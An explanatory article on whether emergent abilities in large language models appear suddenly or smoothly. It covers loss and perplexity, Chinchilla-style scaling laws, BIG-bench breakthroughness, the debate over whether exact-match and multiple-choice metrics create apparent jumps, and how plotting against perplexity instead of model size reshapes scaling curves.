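# Whether emergence in language models is sudden or smooth, and how the choice of metric changes the answer

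## What do emergence, scale and perplexity mean?

In research on large language models, emergence is when large models have an ability that smaller models of the same kind lack. The term spread after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases, from three-digit addition to exam questions, in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) also reported an abrupt change inside the models. Above a certain size, a few internal values grow far larger than the rest in every layer. How sudden such changes look depends partly on the models and partly on how researchers measure success and size.

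### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

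The units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list. Each position in a list is called a hidden dimension. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and update each token's list using information from other tokens' lists. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that control these steps. Kaplan and colleagues estimate their number as 12 × layers × (hidden dimensions)², leaving out the tables that convert tokens into lists. By this estimate, a model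 with 48 layers and 1,600 hidden dimensions has about 1.47 billion parameters.

Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the model text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the program does this over billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), and is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, which let researchers test the same model at several stages.

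### Loss and perplexity

The penalty for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "all" is correct and had a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Had the correct word been one with a probability of 0.08, the penalty would have been 2.53. Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens, where p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second, and so on:

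L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

On general text this quantity is the pre-training loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

perplexity = e^L

A model that has to choose among k equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of exactly k, so a perplexity of 13.30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. For both measures, lower values mean better prediction.

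Dettmers and colleagues give perplexities for five models on C4, a large collection of web text. Taking logarithms gives the losses.

| Parameters | Perplexity | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 3.245 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 2.767 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 2.669 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 2.588 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 2.522 |

The largest model has nearly twice as many parameters as the second largest, and its loss is 0.066 nats lower. This corresponds to a rise in the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 7.5% to 8.0%.

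Perplexities from different models are not always comparable. Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing only models that share a tokenizer. The test text also has to be the same.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, training text or compute grow, as long as the other factors don't limit it. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whether the model was small or large.

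Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with parameters and training text in it together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word of a text isn't fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

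In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data from a published figure and found that the first estimates were off because the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

These constants can be used to compare two DeepMind models trained with similar compute, between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.8172 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00, and Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, so ranking the two models by parameter count alone would put them in the wrong order.

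The formula is an approximation. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the fitting method as still widely used, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical methods fit the same data better, and that the exponent for training text seems to vary with model size. These findings don't change the general shape: each term shrinks steadily, with no threshold. For example, ten times the parameters cuts A/N^α by a factor of 2.2 at any size.

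On some tasks, scores seemed to stay at chance level and then rise sharply as models were scaled up. This was a surprise because models that predict text better tend to do better at most other things, so one might have expected arithmetic or exam scores to rise gradually as the loss fell.

### What researchers mean by "emergent"

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but [...] present in larger models". They add that extrapolating from small models would not have directly predicted it. They say performance is typically near random up to some threshold of scale and well above random after it.

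The short definition is too broad. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it omits suddenness and unpredictability, though both are clearly part of what Wei and colleagues meant. By the same definition, a professional basketball player's skills would be emergent because the player lacked them at the age of five, even though they came from years of small improvements. Later restatements often add suddenness. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, emergent abilities "appear suddenly" once size or compute crosses a threshold. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, stresses in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers never explicitly specify these abilities, because they train the model only to predict the next word.

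An older and wider sense of emergence comes from the study of complex systems. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that large collections of particles have properties that one cannot work out by simple extrapolation from a few of them. CSET observes that practically everything a neural network does is emergent in this sense, since programmers design only its basic structure and the training procedure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey that finds no consensus on the term, notes that the media often use it loosely to mean in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from a few examples in its input.

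*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a surprising test score is not enough to show emergence. It asks for evidence that the network has organised itself internally, so that a compact description of its workings predicts its behaviour without reference to individual parameters. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic, but this skill is not emergent because engineers built it in. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also objects that the 2022 definition ignores mechanisms and gives the false impression that only sudden abilities can be emergent. If everyone had trained only very large models, nobody would know that small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have been called emergent under that definition.

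The objection to the word "emergence" is fair, but it doesn't refute the 2022 observation that scores on certain tests stayed flat over a long range of model sizes and then rose. A graph of scores can be evidence for or against that claim, but showing emergence in the stricter sense requires evidence from inside the network.

### Discontinuous, steep or unpredicted

Much of the argument over emergence conflates whether a change is discontinuous, whether it is steep, and whether anyone could have predicted it. For instance, in reporting on a reanalysis of addition problems, Quanta Magazine (2024) contrasted a "sudden, unpredictable jump" with progress that is "gradual and predictable". That contrast omits changes that are sudden but predictable, or gradual but unforeseen.

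A curve is discontinuous if it jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, however closely the models are spaced in size. An experiment on a handful of models cannot establish this. For example, Google's PaLM made a large gain on a test of word meanings between its 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions. There is no PaLM model between those sizes, so a jump, a steep slope or a steady climb could all produce the same two results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the sharp curve as an idealised limit, which the smooth curves of finite models approach as scale grows.

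Steepness is a matter of degree. Dettmers and colleagues use the term "phase shift" for a large change in some property over a small change in scale, which need not involve a mathematical discontinuity. Predictability depends on which measurements and method the forecaster has.

A steep change can be entirely predictable. Suppose, to put numbers on an example from Zhao, that a model's underlying skill is 40 at 10²⁰ FLOPs of training compute and rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase. A test has 100 questions with difficulties spread evenly between 63 and 67, and a model answers a question correctly once its skill exceeds the difficulty. The score stays at zero while compute grows two hundredfold, to 2 × 10²² FLOPs, then reaches 100 by 5 × 10²², a further increase of only two and a half times. Anyone who had measured the skill and knew the difficulties could have predicted where the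 rise would start and end, but a forecaster with only the test results would have seen only zeros beforehand. If every question had a difficulty of exactly 65, the curve would be discontinuous, at about 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs, and just as easy to predict.

A score can also rise smoothly and still be hard to predict. Suppose it gains 2 points with each of four tenfold increases in compute, then 6 points with each of the next four. Nothing looks like a jump, but a forecaster who extended the early trend would have expected 8 more points instead of 24. In a real forecasting competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, the forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of what models achieved by 2022, according to CSET, while those made in 2022 for the following year were much closer. We can't tell from a missed forecast alone whether the scores rose suddenly or smoothly.

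### The two axes

The vertical axis of an emergence graph shows a model's score under some metric, the rule that turns the model's output into a number. An arithmetic test can give credit only for a fully correct answer, or some credit for each correct digit, and the same outputs can produce different curves under the two rules. For an internal feature, the metric might be the share of layers that contain it.

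Scale, on the horizontal axis, can be measured by parameters, training tokens, training compute, loss or perplexity. Wei and colleagues mostly used compute. They got similar curves with parameters, because most model families had increased compute and parameters roughly in proportion. They left out training tokens because many model families trained every size on the same number. For Gopher and Chinchilla, they also plotted exam scores against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. The curves again looked similar, but Wei and colleagues cautioned that perplexity and compute might not stay correlated as model designs changed.

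The choice matters most when models differ in more than size. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Google's LaMDA with 137 billion and OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance on the same tasks, although both used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A threshold in parameters or FLOPs therefore applies to a particular family of models, and the same ability may appear at a smaller scale in another.

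Developers choose the number of parameters and the amounts of training text and compute before a run begins, but they can measure loss and perplexity only once training is under way. To base a forecast on loss before then, they first have to predict the loss using the scaling law.

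## Do the jumps on benchmarks come from the models or from the scoring?

Much of the evidence for emergent abilities comes from BIG-bench. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. In one task, the model has to name the film that a row of emojis represents. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that the simplest models wrote nonsense, medium-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. On about 5% of the tasks, the organisers saw what they called breakthroughs, meaning rapid rises in score at some threshold of model size.

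### Breakthroughness and linearity

To find such tasks, the organisers calculated two numbers for each curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) restates the formulas. When the models of one family are ordered by size, a step is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring models. R is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest.

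linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

One large step raises the mean a lot but hardly moves the median, so a curve with a single jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points and R is 85, so the breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5, while the linearity is only 2.1. If the scores had climbed from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both numbers would be 3.

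Both formulas use the order of the models by size, but not the sizes themselves. The largest GPT-3 model is more than 13 times the size of the next one down, while most of the smaller models are only two or three times the size of the one below them. So even if scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, the largest jump would still come between the last two models.

### The cases from 2022

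Wei and colleagues drew on BIG-bench and several other tests. These are some of their best-known cases, with the smallest model in each family that scored clearly above chance.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ |
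| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the arithmetic test, scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. On MMLU, models from three families trained with around 10²² FLOPs did no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, every smaller Gopher model scored at chance, and the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above it.

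The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3 failed the test at every size. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and they proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

Wei's longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, has 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven other tasks and 12 prompting or training techniques that help only large models. The 67 tasks are nearly a third of BIG-bench, far more than the organisers' 5%, partly because 42 first rose above chance with a PaLM model and partly because the criterion was looser. Two of the 2022 paper's authors went through the tasks by hand and decided together which curves were flat and then rose, and according to the paper, "near-random"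 is partly a matter of judgement. The 137 entries are also not independent, since 51 are subjects within one exam, all scored in the same way.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring of long answers might make many small improvements look like a single sudden one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this warning into an argument with testable predictions in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

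They start from the assumption that a model's average loss per token on the answers falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and earns credit only if all of them are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

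accuracy ≈ p^k

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens in each answer. The expected number is

wrong tokens ≈ k × (1 − p)

For answers of ten tokens, the two rules give these results:

| Probability that each token is correct | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1.0 |
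| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises by less than three percentage points as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 32 as p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, although the number of wrong tokens falls by two in both cases. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy near p = 0.5 and about 6 near p = 0.95.

We can apply the same arithmetic to real scores. Berti and colleagues cite results on three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose by 21 points between the first two models and by 64 points between the last two, so progress seems to have sped up threefold. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the probability of getting a digit right is the cube root of the accuracy, which gives 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The expected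 number of wrong digits then falls from 2.4 to 1.7 to 0.2. Per tenfold increase in size, that's a fall of 1.9 and then of 1.3, so by this measure progress didn't speed up. This is only a consistency check, because the digit probabilities are calculated from the accuracies. Finding out whether small models really got more digits right requires looking at their answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the curve is so steep because it assumes they are. If a model that got one digit wrong usually got all of them wrong, accuracy would be close to p and would rise no more sharply than p does.

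The argument also assumes the smooth rise in p, which the scaling law for general text can't account for. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 means cutting the loss per token from 0.69 to 0.05 nats, a factor of 13.5. At the 5% or so per doubling of parameters that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text, this would take about 50 doublings. So where scores went from near zero to high within one or two tenfold increases in size, the models must have improved at the individual tokens of the task much faster than at predicting text in general. Exact-match scoring can make this improvement look steeper and later than it was, but it doesn't explain why the improvement was so fast.

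Multiple-choice grading can produce a jump in another way. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo compare this with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one. The same change in probability would only move the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

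A benchmark, though, averages over many questions. If models start answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average rises gradually, even though each question is graded all or nothing. The average jumps only if models start answering many questions correctly at about the same size. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that improvement on the emoji task became more gradual when the organisers made it multiple choice.

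### Small success rates need large tests

Small models can also appear completely unable to do a task because the test is too short. A test with n questions can only give scores in steps of 1/n. One BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues examined, on logical arguments, has 32 questions, so each is worth about 3 percentage points.

The model in the table above that gets each token right half the time gets about one answer in 1,000 right. It has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, a 38% chance on 1,000 questions, and less than a 0.01% chance on 10,000. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with any true success rate up to about 3%. For ten-token answers, a model with a 3% success rate gets about 70% of its tokens right.

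Scoring each token gets much more information from a short test than scoring whole answers. A hundred ten-token answers provide 1,000 tokens, which is enough to estimate p to within about 3 percentage points if the errors are independent. With exact-match scoring, a researcher needs far more questions to detect the same improvement in small models.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on GPT-3 because anyone could send it questions. The four GPT-3 models then available had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the input.

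With exact-match scoring, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated extra test questions and found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^k predicts, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. The geometric fall suggests that treating errors as independent was a reasonable approximation.

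Berti and colleagues are not convinced. They point out that some rescored curves are irregular, and that the paper has no statistical test of how well its formula fits. The plot that shows small models above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

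The objection about the axis is right about the size of the gain, since going from below 10% to nearly 100% is a big change by any ordinary standard. But the plot was meant to check whether small models score above zero, and a logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to do that. A bigger weakness is that the experiment has only four models, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. Four points can't show whether a curve is smooth or has a jump. The experiment does establish that the smaller models' wrong answers were getting closer to the right ones, at least token by token, while exact-match scores hardly moved.

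### Which metrics have the jumps?

The other models that Wei and colleagues had discussed were mostly private, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if jumps belonged to particular tasks and models, the jumps should appear under all reasonable metrics. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

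These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often each metric was used. If most BIG-bench tasks used one of those two metrics, most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answer that many tasks had several metrics, and that the others didn't show the jumps. The result also depends on the threshold for emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, the search counted a curve as emergent only if its breakthroughness was above 100. This requires the median step to be less than 1% of the whole range, so the curve must be almost perfectly flat apart from its jump. Berti and colleagues would lower the threshold to 20, which would include more curves but still exclude a series such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 90%.

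BIG-bench had published LaMDA's outputs, which allowed a more direct check. The researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared. This compares the same outputs under two metrics, so it avoids the problem of how often each metric was used. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in the comparison, and say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, didn't show a jump under multiple-choice grade either.

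Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also warn that anyone who searches BIG-bench for striking curves will find some that are due to noise, because there are tens of thousands of combinations to search. The benchmark has about 220 tasks, each with up to 40 or so metrics and results from about 10 model families.

### Making jumps on purpose

If the choice of metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to create one where nobody has seen one before. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tried this with image models because, as far as they knew, no one had reported sudden abilities in them.

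For "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the score stayed near zero for small networks and then rose sharply. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. The share of single characters classified correctly rose steadily with size, but when a model earned credit only for getting every character in a short sequence right, the curve looked like a published case of emergence. The same all-or-nothing scoring also produced an apparent jump in a third type of network, trained on handwritten digits.

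These experiments show that a metric alone can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They don't establish how many of the jumps in language models arose this way, because the researchers chose the cutoffs and sequence lengths that produced the effect.

The 2023 paper's claim became more cautious between the preprint and the final version. The preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the final version called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that the results do not rule out emergence in language models. Schaeffer was blunter with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence fits the final version's wording better.

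### Wei's replies

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. In Wei's view, 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. According to Quanta Magazine, Koyejo thinks that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, and that the score should reflect this.

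Exact match and edit distance are both reasonable metrics, but they suit different purposes. A shop that uses a model to add up bills needs to know how often the total is right. A researcher who wants to know whether a slightly larger model will manage the task learns more from how wrong the totals are. Edit distance isn't ideal for the researcher either, because it doesn't measure the numerical size of the error. If each digit is one token and the answer is 378, then 376 and 978 get the same score.

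Wei's other main reply is that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score. They would have to extrapolate the substitute from small models to the large one, then convert it into accuracy. When Wei wrote, nobody had shown that this worked well. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks. It improved even among small LaMDA models whose scores were near chance, but they couldn't predict from it when the scores would start rising sharply.

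In the example with ten-token answers, suppose three models have p = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, each ten times the size of the one before. If the trend in p continues and errors stay independent, the next two models will get 11% and 35% of the answers fully right, although the first three scored below 3%. To forecast those scores, a forecaster would have to choose the substitute metric before seeing the larger models, and both assumptions would have to hold outside the range of the data. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that improvement was smoother under some metrics than others, but they compared metrics on existing models rather than predicting the performance of unseen ones. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made a similar criticism, telling Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

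Some critics argued that an ordinary rise can look abrupt when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Wei replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic scores on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the logarithmic scale because developers increase model size by multiples, with each PaLM model about eight times as large as the last. Other critics said that the curve would be continuous if there were enough models of intermediate size. Wei thinks this may well be true but misses the point, because someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted the rise.

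### Jumps under partial credit

Wei also argues that some jumps remain under softer metrics. Part of the evidence comes from three BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes out an answer. Wei and colleagues scored these tasks with every metric BIG-bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit by measuring how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The scores rose sharply at the same model size under every metric.

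This is weaker evidence than it seems. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum scores also dropped steeply when the chance of an error per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU multiplies together its scores for the overlap of single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero because it has no sequence of four words. For a smooth curve, partial credit has to be roughly proportional to the number of correct tokens.

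The loss on the correct answer is a better test, because it has no cutoff and doesn't require several correct tokens in a row. On three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell even in small models, but fell faster from about the size at which scores rose sharply. Wei considers this bend especially clear for a task on converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Exact-match scoring can't cause a bend in the loss. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still contains jumps even with continuous metrics or one-step predictions. Later experiments have also found thresholds under continuous scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that training runs differing only in their seed can fall into two separate clusters under a continuous score.

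Wei's last example is of tasks where performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. It's hard to see how p^k could produce this, because if p rises steadily, so does p^k, whatever the length of the answer. A dip in accuracy means either that p fell or that errors became less likely to occur together.

### What both sides can accept

Most of these findings are compatible. Small models get better at some tasks before their exact-match scores rise. Wei and colleagues reported this in 2022 for all six of the BIG-bench tasks they checked, and the rescored GPT-3 outputs also suggest it. The share of fully correct answers can still stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise quickly. Nobody disputes those scores, and they are the relevant ones for someone who needs correct answers, as in accounting, where getting half the digits right isn't enough.

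Researchers disagree about how many jumps would disappear with a suitable metric and whether the rest could have been predicted. The claim that scoring explains all of the jumps is hard to reconcile with the bends in the loss. But a flat curve followed by a rise is weak evidence that a model suddenly acquired something new, unless someone has checked the underlying probabilities and used a large enough test. For many of the 137 listed abilities, the evidence is a curve of this kind.

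Neither side had a working prediction method in 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommended forecasting with continuous or linear metrics, or using much larger tests for anyone who prefers exact match. This is sensible advice for arithmetic, but it turned out not to be enough for multiple-choice questions.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's raw probabilities become its score. They tested five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, many of them at several checkpoints, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

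For each question, the calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it could have written. The probabilities of just the listed options are then rescaled to add up to 1. Either the Brier score or accuracy can be computed from these rescaled probabilities.

For each question, the researchers measured the correlation between training compute and the result at each stage. A correlation of 1 means more compute always goes with a higher score, and 0 means there is no relation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 with the logarithm of the raw probability. After rescaling, only about 40% did. Converting to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting to accuracy weakened the correlation again. Other benchmarks had the same pattern. The expected order of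 the metrics held in 82% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

The big loss happens at the rescaling step because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.6 and the others have 0, it answers incorrectly. The Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared errors over all four options, also rises from 0.48 in the first case to 0.72 in the second. So even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not be enough to predict the score.

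A larger model can give the correct option a higher raw probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong when the smaller one gets it right. Suppose the small model gives the correct option a raw probability of 0.04 and each of three wrong options 0.01. After rescaling, the correct option has 57%, so the model gets the question right. The larger model gives the correct option 0.08, but it gives one wrong option 0.12 and the other two 0.01 each. The correct option then has only 36% after rescaling, and the model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

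Two earlier studies had found signs of this. Wei and colleagues found that, on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers stayed close together across small models and separated at about the size where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-bench tasks with high linearity and 6 with high breakthroughness. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy climbed once a model's perplexity on general text dropped below 8, and in the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap in probability between correct and wrong options began to widen at the same point. Accuracy depended on this gap, and rose even though wrong options didn't generally become less probable.

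Replacing multiple-choice grade with the Brier score removed the jumps in the LaMDA results, but in the later study the Brier score was hardly easier to predict from compute than the rescaled probabilities it was calculated from. A smooth curve through the scores of existing models therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the next one.

The figures of 90% and 40% describe single questions, but most forecasts are about the average over a whole benchmark, where some of the noise should cancel out. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that it doesn't cancel completely, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They don't measure how large the remaining error is for whole benchmarks. They propose fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question and using these trends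 to predict when the correct option will be the most probable. They leave open whether such trends are regular enough to extrapolate.

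## What can a change from model size to perplexity do to a curve?

Changing the measure of scale from model size to perplexity keeps every score the same but moves the points on a graph sideways, closer together in some places and further apart in others. The same rise can therefore look sudden on one graph and gradual on another. Changing the scoring metric instead moves the points up or down.

### The chain rule

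Suppose that a model's score on a task depends only on its loss L, through some function f. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and expect it to hold for models that share their pre-training data. Loss in turn depends on the number of parameters N. For models trained on the same amount of text, the curve against size is

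score = f(L(N))

and by the chain rule its slope is

d(score)/dN = f′(L) × dL/dN

The factor f′(L) is how fast the score changes with loss, and it belongs to the task. The factor dL/dN is how fast loss changes with size, and it has nothing to do with the task. In the scaling law with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, it is

dL/dN = −αA/N^(α+1), with α + 1 ≈ 1.35

At 1 billion parameters, the loss falls at a rate of 0.124 nats per extra billion. At 100 billion, the rate is 0.00025 nats, about 500 times lower. If a score rose in a straight line as the loss fell, its curve against size would therefore be about 500 times steeper at 1 billion parameters than at 100 billion. On a logarithmic size axis, the slope of the loss becomes −αA/N^α, and the difference shrinks to a factor of five.

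These figures don't depend much on the exact formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the slopes directly from a grid of about 400 training runs, without assuming a scaling law. They found that dL/dN shrinks roughly as a power of N, with an exponent of about 1.3.

### Three models on three axes

The table applies the same constants to three models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The last three columns give each model's position on an axis that runs from the smallest model (0%) to the largest (100%). The perplexity axis runs from high to low, so better models are on the right.

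| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity | Linear size axis | Logarithmic size axis | Perplexity axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.306 | 10.04 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 2.110 | 8.25 | 9% | 50% | 72% |
| 100 billion | 2.021 | 7.55 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The small models bunch together at the left of the linear axis, and the large ones at the right of the perplexity axis. Using loss instead of perplexity changes little, since it puts the middle model at 69%. The original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues give perplexities 0.2 to 0.3 lower, but the middle model is still at 72%.

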